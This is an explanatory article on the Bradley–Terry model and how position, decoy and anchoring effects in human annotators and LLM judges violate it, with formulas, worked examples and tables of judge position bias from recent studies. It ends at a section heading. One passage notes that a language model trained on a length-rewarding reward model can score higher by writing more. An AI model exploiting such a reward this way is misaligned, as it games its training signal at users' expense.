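# Position, decoy and anchoring effects as violations of the Bradley–Terry model

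## What does the Bradley–Terry model assume about a comparison?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that gives each of two things one number for its strength and uses those numbers to determine the probability that one is chosen over the other. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Statisticians have since applied it to college sports, wine tasting and journal citations. Developers of language models now use it to turn choices between two answers into a score, then train their models to earn a high score.

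Both people and machines can show context effects, which are changes in the choice between two responses that come from something other than the prompt and the responses' own rewards. A response may gain from coming first (a position effect), a third response that hardly anyone picks may shift the choice between the other two (a decoy effect), and a score seen beforehand may pull a later judgment towards it (an anchoring effect). The Bradley–Terry model has no term for any of these effects.

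### Preference data, reward models and judges

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2026) textbook of the same name describes in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards responses that score well.

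One item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response an annotator chose. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with one response that simply answers no and another that adds who Oppenheimer was. The annotator does not score the responses. Developers later fit a reward model to these choices, and the model can then score responses that no annotator saw.

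The annotator can be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score responses. When its choices replace human ones in the training data, they are called AI-generated preference labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that current RLHF research relies on both human and AI-generated labels. Machine labels are plentiful. In *DIAL*, a study of how to correct LLM judges by Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), 21 judges produced more than 410,000 judgments. Like a person, a judge that compares two responses reads both before it decides, so either response can affect how it reads the other.

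### The formula and its training loss

Write r_i for the reward of response i and r_j for the reward of response j. The Bradley–Terry model is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward gap, Δ, is the difference r_i − r_j. The logistic function, σ, turns this gap into the probability that i is chosen over j. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, Δ is the log-odds of i over j, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that i is chosen and the probability that j is chosen. Predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. Older texts use a positive strength π_i = e^(r_i) and write the same probability as π_i / (π_i + π_j).

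The usual reward model, in Lambert's description, is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. It reads the prompt and one response, and never sees the competing response. This makes it a pointwise reward model. The two responses meet only in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

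Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probabilities of choosing A and B are 0.731 and 0.269. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chose A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the annotator chose B. Training on a choice of A raises the gap with a gradient of size 0.269, while a choice of B lowers it with a gradient of size 0.731, so a surprising label changes the model more than an expected one.

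If 1,000 annotators judge this pair and 731 choose A, the upward pushes add up to 731 × 0.269 and the downward pushes to 269 × 0.731. These are equal, so the gap stays at 1. If 800 chose A instead, the gap would grow to ln(800/200) = 1.39. Given enough freedom, the fit settles where the predicted share equals the observed share. The arithmetic is the same whether the 800 chose A because they found it more accurate or because it was always on the left of the screen.

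### Swapping, chaining and the rest of the screen

The formula contains three separate assumptions, and a judge can break one while keeping the others.

One assumption is that display order has no effect. If A wins 73% of the time when it comes first, it must also win 73% of the time when it comes second, because the formula uses only the two rewards, not their positions. Swapping the labels i and j only flips the sign of Δ.

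The model also assumes that log-odds add along a chain. If we know the log-odds that a beats b and that b beats c, we can add them to get the log-odds that a beats c, without comparing a and c directly.

The last assumption is that a response's reward does not depend on what else the annotator sees. The reward of A is the same whether the annotator compares A with a strong response or a weak one, with or without a third response on the page, and before or after reading someone else's score.

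Sun and colleagues make the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions explicit by deriving its formula from a description of how annotators choose. Every response has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each annotator misjudges each value by some amount and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The errors may depend on the prompt, the response and the annotator, but not on the response's position or the alternatives it is compared with.

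### Testing the chain rule

Hamilton and colleagues trace the chain rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In odds rather than log-odds it is a multiplication:

odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) = odds(a over c).

Here are two sets of choice probabilities for the same three responses.

| Comparison | Set that passes | Odds | Set that fails | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 | 2 |
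| b over c | 0.750 | 3 | 0.750 | 3 |
| a over c | 0.857 | 6 | 0.700 | 2.33 |

In the passing set, 2 × 3 = 6, as the chain rule requires. In the failing set the product is also 6, but the observed odds of a over c are only 2.33. The failing set still gives a consistent ranking, since most annotators prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, but the chain rule also fixes how large the majority for a over c must be. Rewards that fit the first two rows must put a above c by ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79, while a share of 70% requires a gap of 0.85. No three rewards fit all three rows. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities.

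An equivalent version, which Luce and Suppes published in 1965 as the product rule, is that under the Bradley–Terry model the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" must be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Both cycles have probability 1/14 in the passing set, but their probabilities are 0.150 and 0.058 in the failing set.

The rule is also sufficient, so data that obey it always have a Bradley–Terry representation. To construct one, we set the reward of one response, c, to zero and define the reward of every other response as its log-odds against c. In the passing set this gives r_c = 0, r_b = ln 3 = 1.10 and r_a = ln 6 = 1.79. The gap between a and b is ln 2, as the first row requires. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) uses the same idea for much more general data, multiplying odds along any path to the zero point. The rule guarantees that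 every path gives the same result.

Two cautions apply before a failed chain is read as a context effect, and the first concerns the choice of curve. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and its scores add up on a slightly different scale. From the first two rows of the table, it predicts 0.865 for a over c, while Bradley–Terry predicts 0.857. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits. A miss of one percentage point may therefore come from the choice of curve, but a drop to 0.70 is far too large for that.

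Mixing different kinds of annotators is the more serious problem. Suppose half of them follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for a, b and c, and the other half choose at random. The pooled shares are 69% for a over b, 69% for b over c and 74% for a over c. Under the model, the first two shares imply odds of 4.97 for a over c, but the pooled odds are 2.86. The pooled choices violate the model even though no annotator reacts to position, a third response or an earlier score. An experimenter therefore has to change the context to show a context effect.

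### Luce's axiom and the irrelevant alternative

So far every choice has been between two responses. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for sets of any size. It concerns a response *a* that belongs to a smaller set within a larger one. The probability of choosing *a* from the larger set should equal the probability that the choice falls in the smaller set, times the probability of choosing *a* when only the smaller set is offered.

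For example, the passing responses in the table have strengths in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Suppose annotators who see all three choose response a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. They then choose either a or b 90% of the time, and when they see only those two, they choose a over b two thirds of the time. Since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, the axiom holds. Luce's model applied to pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which is why some authors call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

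When every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are on offer. In the example, the odds of a over b are 2 to 1 with or without c.

Xu and colleagues argue that choices between texts cannot obey this rule in general, because two texts can differ in wording and mean the same. They imagine three messages that guess somebody's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline", in a population where half love dogs and half love cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If "feline" is added, IIA with equal rewards predicts a third for each message, even though a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch. A more plausible result is one half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the others, which raises the odds of "dog" over "cat"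 from 1 to 2.

Dog lovers and cat lovers in this population cancel out when "dog" is compared with "cat" or "feline", and everybody is indifferent between "cat" and "feline", so all three pairwise probabilities are one half. These probabilities satisfy the chain rule, and a Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards fits them perfectly. Someone testing a reward model therefore cannot treat a good fit on pairs as evidence that IIA holds for three responses. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw minor for the usual pipeline of pairwise labels and a reward model. The problems they demonstrate arise mostly with longer lists of responses and other training algorithms.

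### Why isolated pairs cannot test the rule

Luce's axiom relates choices from a set to choices from its subsets. A pair has no smaller subset that still offers a choice, so, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, the axiom places no restriction on data from pairs alone. The chain rule applies to pairs only where they form a loop, such as a–b, b–c and a–c. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that data without such a loop cannot contradict the model. Their example is the star design, common in experimental economics and psychology, in which participants compare one reference option with each of the others but never compare the others among themselves. The model fits any set of percentages from such an experiment perfectly, because each new option adds its own free parameter.

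Preference data for reward models are usually sparser than a star, in which one item is compared with each of the others. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot arenas, websites where people vote between answers from two language models. One arena had 130 models and over 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, the items are individual responses, and each response is typically compared only once. N responses therefore give about N/2 comparisons, with no loops. If every response had its own free reward, such data could never contradict the Bradley–Terry model.

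In practice, developers fit a function, usually a neural network, that computes rewards from features of the text, instead of fitting a separate reward for each response. Responses with similar features get similar rewards, so the model can score responses that were not in its training data. Sharing one function also links otherwise separate pairs, which makes bad fits possible. A bad fit has at least two possible explanations. The network may miss something about the texts, or the judge's choices may violate the Bradley–Terry model. Data from isolated pairs give little help in telling these apart.

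A direct test of IIA needs choices from a larger set and from its subsets, but an indirect test does not need both. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe a design with one triple, {a, b, c}, and three pairs in which a, b and c each face a fourth option d, but none of the pairs within the triple. If a beats d more often than b does, but people choose b more often than a from the triple, no set of Luce strengths can account for both results.

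### A term for display order

Display order is the easiest assumption to relax, and statisticians did so long before anybody used language models as judges. Davidson and Beaver added one parameter to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. In log-odds, their extension for i against j is

log-odds = Δ + b when i comes first,
log-odds = Δ − b when i comes second.

The order effect, b, is the amount a response gains in log-odds because the judge sees it first. A positive b favours the first response, a negative b favours the second, and b = 0 gives the ordinary model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the extension in its older form, where the probability that i wins when it comes first is γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j), so b = ln γ. Their examples are taste tests, where a sample may do better because the taster tries it first, and sport,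 where γ is home advantage.

With b = 0.5, response A in the earlier pair (Δ = 1) wins 82% of the time in first place and 62% in second, and remains the favourite in both. For a closer pair, with Δ = 0.3, the figures are 69% and 45%, so the order determines which response wins more often. This happens whenever b is larger in magnitude than the reward gap. The same judge can therefore look stable on easy pairs and erratic on close ones without any change in b.

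Averaging the two log-odds gives back the gap Δ exactly, but averaging the two probabilities gives 72.0% for Δ = 1, where the gap alone would give 73.1%. Cai and colleagues show that probabilities averaged this way generally do not fit any Bradley–Terry model, which matters for the common practice of asking a judge twice.

An unrecorded order effect can also look like a broken chain. If the three passing responses have an order effect of 0.5, and a is always shown before b, b before c and a before c, the observed odds become 3.3, 4.9 and 9.9. The first two multiply to 16.3, well above 9.9, because their product includes the order effect twice and the third includes it only once. If the display order is recorded, the order effect can explain the mismatch.

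Again, whether we can estimate b depends on loops. A pair shown in only one order gives us Δ + b, but not Δ and b separately. If we show the pair in both orders, b is half the difference between the two log-odds. Cai and colleagues prove that this is one case of a wider condition. A design that shows every pair in a single order can also suffice, provided the comparisons connect all the items and contain at least one loop around which the order effects do not cancel. For example, if we show item i before j, j before k, and k before i, the three reward gaps add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. Isolated pairs in a single order, which are the cheapest data to collect, fail the condition.

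The extension itself assumes that b is the same for every pair. Butler and Whelan also describe a looser version that gives each item two strengths, one for home and one for away. Cai and colleagues give each LLM judge its own b and keep it constant across that judge's comparisons.

### Tastes that a reward can hold

A judge's liking for long answers, bulleted lists or a flattering tone need not conflict with the Bradley–Terry model, which does not assume anything about what should count as good. If a bulleted list adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds against every opponent, the response's reward is 0.5 higher, and the reward model can learn this like anything else about the text. Cai and colleagues list three known biases of LLM judges: towards a position, towards long answers, and towards the judge's own writing. Only the position bias is inherently a context effect, because a response's length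 and authorship are the same in every comparison.

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a package that lets users model an item's strength using the item's own characteristics, with separate terms for order effects and other effects specific to a single contest. A standard reward model has no such separate terms. If bulleted responses happened to come first in most of the training pairs, the labels would reflect both a preference for bullets and a preference for the first response, and the model would include both in its score for bullets.

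An experimenter can distinguish context effects from tastes by choosing what to vary. To test for a context effect, the experimenter leaves both responses unchanged and switches their order, adds a third response or reveals an earlier score. If the choice probabilities change, the cause lies outside the two responses. To test for a taste, the experimenter edits one response and compares the edited version with many opponents. If the taste fits the model, the edit shifts the log-odds by the same amount against each opponent. Cases are harder to classify when the shift depends on the opponent, for example when 200 extra words help against a short answer but make no difference against a long one. Length is still a property of the response, but a single reward for each response may not be able to express an effect that varies by opponent.

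## How far does presentation order change the choice?

An order effect is the easiest context effect to test, because the experimenter only has to swap the two responses. The order effect, b, is half the resulting change in log-odds. In recent measurements of LLM judges, it ranges from almost zero to large enough to outweigh nearly any difference in quality. The same judge can also favor the first response on one task and the second on another.

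### Order effects in people

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes how Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. The reward gaps between identical pairs are zero, so any systematic difference comes from position. The rightmost pair had an advantage of ln(40/12) = 1.2 in log-odds over the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

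The experiment shows why researchers can't find an order effect by asking annotators about it. It does not measure how large the effect is when someone compares two different texts.

Evidence from people who compare AI responses is thin. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,025 human judgments on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A to response B in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. An order effect of 0.3 to 0.6 would produce these shares on evenly matched pairs. However, the shares measure an order effect only if responses were labelled A or B at random. Five language models wrote the responses for each instruction, and if the better responses tended to be A, annotators would favour A without any order effect. Only one annotator judged each pair, so we also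 cannot compare choices on the same pair in both orders.

Testing an LLM judge is simpler than testing a person, who may remember the first answer when shown the same pair again, because the LLM can start each comparison with no memory of the last.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B in both orders and never declares a tie. It may choose A both times, B both times, the response in the first slot both times, or the response in the second slot both times. Mikhailov and colleagues call the last two outcomes a first-slot lock and a second-slot lock. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, and the flip rate is the remaining share.

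Position consistency can be low even without an order effect. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward gap of 1 in A's favor and no order effect (b = 0), picks A 73% of the time in either order. If its two verdicts are independent, they agree in 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of cases. In the other 39%, the judge picks the same slot both times, split evenly between the first slot and the second.

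Now let b = 1. The judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Position consistency falls to 50%, while first-slot locks make up 44% of cases and second-slot locks 6%. The balance between the two kinds of lock is therefore more informative about b than the flip rate.

We can make this exact. The probabilities of the two locks are

first-slot lock = σ(Δ + b) × σ(−Δ + b),
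second-slot lock = σ(−Δ − b) × σ(Δ − b).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, dividing the first line by the second gives e^(Δ + b) × e^(−Δ + b) = e^(2b). The reward gap cancels, so

b = ½ ln(first-slot locks / second-slot locks).

In the example, ½ ln(0.44/0.06) gives the correct value, 1. The formula also works on a pool of pairs with different reward gaps, as long as b is the same for all of them and the two verdicts on each pair are independent given its gap. It also holds in the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

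Two recent papers use other measures. Mikhailov and colleagues compute a position score by averaging verdicts over both orders, with +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. A judge that always chooses the same response scores 0, because that response is first once and second once. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) defines position bias as the absolute difference between the first slot's share of wins and one half, again over both orders, so it does not show which slot the judge favours.

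Both summaries depend on the pairs as well as the judge. With b = 0.5, the first slot wins 62% of the time on evenly matched pairs but only 52% when every reward gap is 3. A biased judge can therefore look nearly neutral on a benchmark with easy pairs.

### Early measurements

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published the first widely used figures in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders on 65% of pairs, chose the first slot both times on 30% and the second slot both times on 5%. By the formula above, its b was about 0.9. An early version of Claude was consistent on only 24% of pairs and chose the first slot both times on 75%. This was a severe test because the answers in each pair came from two runs of GPT-3.5 and were usually close in quality, so order could easily affect the choice.

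Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) that the order of the answers can change how models rank. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make the weaker model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing which answer came first.

Harrison Lee and colleagues measured the effect of presentation order on judges that supply training labels in *RLAIF* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest preferred the same position in both orders, and so gave contradictory labels, on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

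### Repeatable and still biased

Developers often check a judge by giving it the same comparison several times. This measures test–retest reliability, the agreement between the judge's verdicts on identical inputs. A judge that always picks the first response would score perfectly, even though swapping the order would always change which response it picked.

Norman and colleagues found less extreme versions of this judge. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models from nine providers, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at 0. For 17 judges, they ran each comparison three to five times in both orders on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs, labelled for objective correctness.

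The table gives their results for eight judges. The test–retest score corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
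| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest score and also the largest position bias. Minimax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but its flips mostly cancelled out because some favoured the first slot and others the second. Nearly all of Qwen's flips seem to have gone in one direction. Minimax was also the least repeatable of the 17 judges, so some of its flips may have been random variation that would have appeared without swapping the order.

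The absolute size of the position bias figures is hard to interpret. Without ties, the first slot's share of wins can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate, since every consistent pair gives each slot one win. For Qwen this limit is 0.095, but the reported figure is 0.192, and several other judges also exceed their limits. Ties in the count could explain this, or the figures could be the difference between the two slots' shares, which is twice the distance from one half. The ranking of judges is more trustworthy than any conversion of these figures into b.

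The newest large models did well as a group, with exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, changed their verdict on fewer than 4% of pairs on either benchmark. GPT-5.4, released in March, did so on about 11%. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason at length before answering, would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini did. The experiment switched off or limited this reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so it didn't measure how these models behave when they reason freely.

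These results may not carry over to later models. Norman and colleagues point out that providers also update the models behind their services, sometimes without notice. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026), a study of files that give an AI agent an expert's knowledge and persona, already used newer models on its judging panel: Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

### Slots, criteria and languages

PRIMEAPE shows both the direction and the size of the effect. Mikhailov and colleagues gave twelve judges each pair in both orders and asked them to pick a winner or declare a tie on five criteria. The last column of the table applies the lock formula to their results. These values are approximate because the lock rates are averages over criteria and languages that may have different order effects.

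| Judge | Position score | First-slot locks (%) | Second-slot locks (%) | Position consistency (%) | b from locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7 | 3.5 | 31.1 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 70.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 67.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +0.01 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 86.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.00 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 87.4 | −0.2 |
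| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 83.2 | −0.9 |

Across all twelve judges, 15.0% of decisions were first-slot locks, where the judge chose whichever response came first in both orders, and 4.2% were second-slot locks. The verdict stayed the same in 64.8% of decisions. In the remaining 16%, which a count of locks alone would miss, the judge declared a tie in one order and chose a response in the other.

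A model can have a position score near zero and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped. DeepSeek-V3 changed 22% of its verdicts after a swap, but its estimated b is zero because it had almost equal numbers of locks in each direction. Its labels would be noisy without favouring either slot.

GPT-5 had the opposite pattern, with its few locks going mostly to the second slot. It kept 83% of its verdicts, more than GPT-4o-mini, even though its estimated b is larger in magnitude. This is possible because log-odds measure an effect relative to the randomness in a judge's choices. A judge with sharp preferences can have a large b and still be consistent, provided most of its reward gaps are larger than b in magnitude.

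The effect also varied by criterion, with an average position score of +0.20 for relevance, +0.17 for safety, +0.14 for truthfulness, +0.12 for overall quality and +0.06 for naturalness. The safety result is consistent with order mattering most when responses are hard to tell apart, because annotators called 95% of safety comparisons a tie. Relevance fits less well, since it had the highest position score but ties in only 43% of human judgments.

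The scores were higher for English (+0.21), Norwegian and Spanish (both +0.20) than for Urdu (+0.11), French (+0.09), Yoruba (+0.08) and Hindi (+0.07). Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to language alone. The English part had more instructions, a different mix of tasks and responses from older models. French and Hindi also used a different prompt template from the other languages. The calculation includes only comparisons with readable verdicts in both orders, and several judges often failed to give a readable verdict in Yoruba.

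### The fitted order effect in three judges

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated the order effect by fitting a statistical model. They used SummEval, a dataset of news summaries with human ratings, and turned the ratings into pairwise choices. Three LLM judges, run at temperature 0, saw each pair in both orders and answered with a single letter for the first summary, the second summary or a tie.

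Their model gives each pair a preference strength θ and each judge a position parameter β. The log-odds of A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. This is the order-effect model with Δ = 2θ and b = 2β, so b is twice their published estimate of β. The last column of the table converts b into the first summary's share of non-tied verdicts on an evenly matched pair.

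| Judge | Published β | b | First-slot locks | Second-slot locks | First slot's share at Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | 1% |

All three estimates show a preference for the second slot, although the uncertainty range for DeepSeek includes zero. As a check on the fitted values, the lock counts for GPT-4o-mini give ½ ln(27/273) = −1.16, almost identical to the fitted −1.14. The same formula gives −0.29 for DeepSeek. For Claude Haiku it gives −3.3, much weaker than the fitted −4.7, but that calculation depends on a single first-slot lock. At either value, the judge chooses the second summary almost regardless of its content. With b = −4.7, a summary in the first slot needs a reward advantage of 4.7 to win half of the decisive verdicts, whereas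 the same advantage would win 99% of them if order had no effect.

In the study by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on about 12% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped. On SummEval, it gave different verdicts in the two orders on 908 pairs, excluding those with ties. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of human disagreement on the dataset covers 1,000 pairs, so if Haiku judged the same set, it changed its verdict on about nine in ten. The SummEval result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones if an order effect is a fixed trait of a judge.

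GPT-4o-mini's position bias even changed direction, favouring the second slot on SummEval (b ≈ −1.1) and the first slot on PRIMEAPE (b ≈ +0.6). The tasks, prompts and response pairs all differed, so any of them could be the cause. A developer therefore cannot assume that a b measured on one task applies to another, even for the same judge.

A third study of GPT-4o-mini gives only weak support for a first-slot preference, because it is unclear what the verdict "A" refers to. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked the model to compare 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each, randomising the order between trials. The most common verdict was "A" on 21 pairs (72%), which Yagubyan reports as a preference for the first position (p = 0.024). But on the median pair, only 4% of verdicts differed from the most common one. If "A" means the first slot, the model must have chosen the same slot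 almost every time on half of the pairs, whichever response was there. If "A" means a particular response, stable preferences would explain the 4%, but the 72% would not measure an order effect.

### Close pairs are the most vulnerable

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Lin Shi and colleagues studied how response quality affects position bias, using 15 LLM judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. Judges were least likely to choose the same response in both orders when the two models that wrote the responses had similar win rates, and they became more consistent as the gap in win rates grew. The length of the prompt and responses mattered much less.

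Peiyi Wang and colleagues had found a similar contrast with GPT-4 as the judge. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 46% of questions when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it compared Vicuna-13B with the clearly weaker Alpaca-13B.

A constant b is enough to produce this pattern. With b = 0.5, moving a response from second to first place raises its chance of winning by 24 percentage points at Δ = 0, 20 at Δ = 1, 11 at Δ = 2 and 5 at Δ = 3. The added log-odds are the same each time, but they change a probability less when it is already close to 1. So the finding by Shi and colleagues does not show that b itself grows on close pairs.

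Order effects also distort the measure of quality. A judge that chooses by position alone gives each response one win across the two orders, which pulls the measured win rates towards one half. Strong order effects can therefore make two models look closer in quality than they are, so some of the observed relation between the quality gap and order effects may come from the measurement itself. Human labels or objectively correct answers would give a more independent measure of the gap.

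The lock formula can be used to test whether b changes. If b is constant, the ratio of first-slot to second-slot locks should be the same for close and lopsided pairs, even though close pairs produce more locks of both kinds. If the ratio is further from 1 for close pairs, the order effect itself is stronger for those pairs.

The results from JudgeBench add indirect evidence. Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate among judges rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. The rate rose from 0.077 to 0.253 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.127 to 0.380 for GPT-4o-mini. Repeated verdicts were also generally somewhat less stable on JudgeBench, so order does not account for the whole rise. Qwen 3 8B gives a cleaner comparison because its test–retest score fell only from 0.992 to 0.979 while its flip rate nearly doubled.

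JudgeBench labels its pairs by objective correctness, so a weak judge may be unable to detect a large difference between two responses. Excluding ties, Qwen, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini matched the correct label only 65% to 68% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it about 96% of the time, and their flip rates fell on this benchmark. A large difference between responses protects against an order effect only if the judge perceives it.

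As a language model improves, the sampled responses compared in preference data may all be good and differ only in small ways. Display order influences annotators most in these close comparisons, which are also where their judgment is most needed.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause of the order effect is the label on each response. Prompts usually call the responses "A" and "B", and the judge answers with a letter, so a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for the first slot. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing the assistants' names in the prompt. The share of pairs on which Claude chose the first slot in both orders fell from 75% to 11%, and the share for the second slot rose from 0% to 29%. They concluded that Claude favored the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed, so its preference for the first slot did not depend on the name.

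Chujie Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about multiple-choice exams in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024). Models tended to give extra probability to particular option letters, independently of the options' content. Removing the letters reduced the bias considerably. The exam questions had correct answers, so the result supports the label explanation for judges only by analogy.

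The BayesJudge experiment cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because whichever summary came first was labeled "Assistant A". It does rule out a general preference for the letter A, since GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku mostly chose B. An experimenter could separate letter from position by showing each response in each position with each letter.

The other main explanation is how language models process text. Most use causal attention, in which each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. The model can therefore use the first response when reading the second, but not the reverse. Models also encode the distance between words, which can give more weight to text close to where the answer begins. Ziqi Wang and colleagues found in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2025) that causal attention generally favours distant text, while the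 common method of encoding distance favours nearby text. In a pairwise prompt, causal attention would then favour the first response and distance encoding the second.

They then made attention between the responses bidirectional and assigned positions by each response's importance instead of its place in the prompt. This made the output independent of the original order and improved accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing judges. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and choice, because they changed the proposed cause and observed the result. But order can only affect the model through these mechanisms and through labels tied to the slots, so removing them would necessarily remove the effect. It is still unclear why models built on similar principles differ so much in the size and direction of b.

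Model size alone does not explain position bias. Small and cheap models tended to have the largest bias in the tests by Norman and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.002. But in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the full model had a larger bias than the mini version, at 0.083 against 0.013. The mini version flipped more often, at 13.7% against 11.4%, but its flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

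## Do length and the response shown alongside break the model?

A preference for long answers fits the Bradley–Terry model if the extra words add the same amount to an answer's log-odds of winning against every opponent. Only some forms of length preference meet this condition.

### A fixed bonus per word

Write q_i for the reward that response i would earn if length did not matter, L_i for its length in hundreds of words, and w for the log-odds that each extra hundred words adds. The log-odds of i over j are

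log-odds = (q_i − q_j) + w(L_i − L_j) = (q_i + wL_i) − (q_j + wL_j).

The right-hand side is a difference between two scores, each depending on only one response, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with reward r_i = q_i + wL_i. A reward model fitted to these choices learns to reward length, and a language model trained on it can score higher by writing more. This may be bad for users, but a test of the chain rule cannot detect it, because the choices satisfy the rule.

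The bonus per word can change with length. If each doubling of length adds the same log-odds, so that going from 100 to 200 words helps as much as going from 200 to 400, the reward contains a multiple of log L_i. The bonus still splits into two scores, one for each response. The reward can include any function of a response's own length.

### A bonus that levels off

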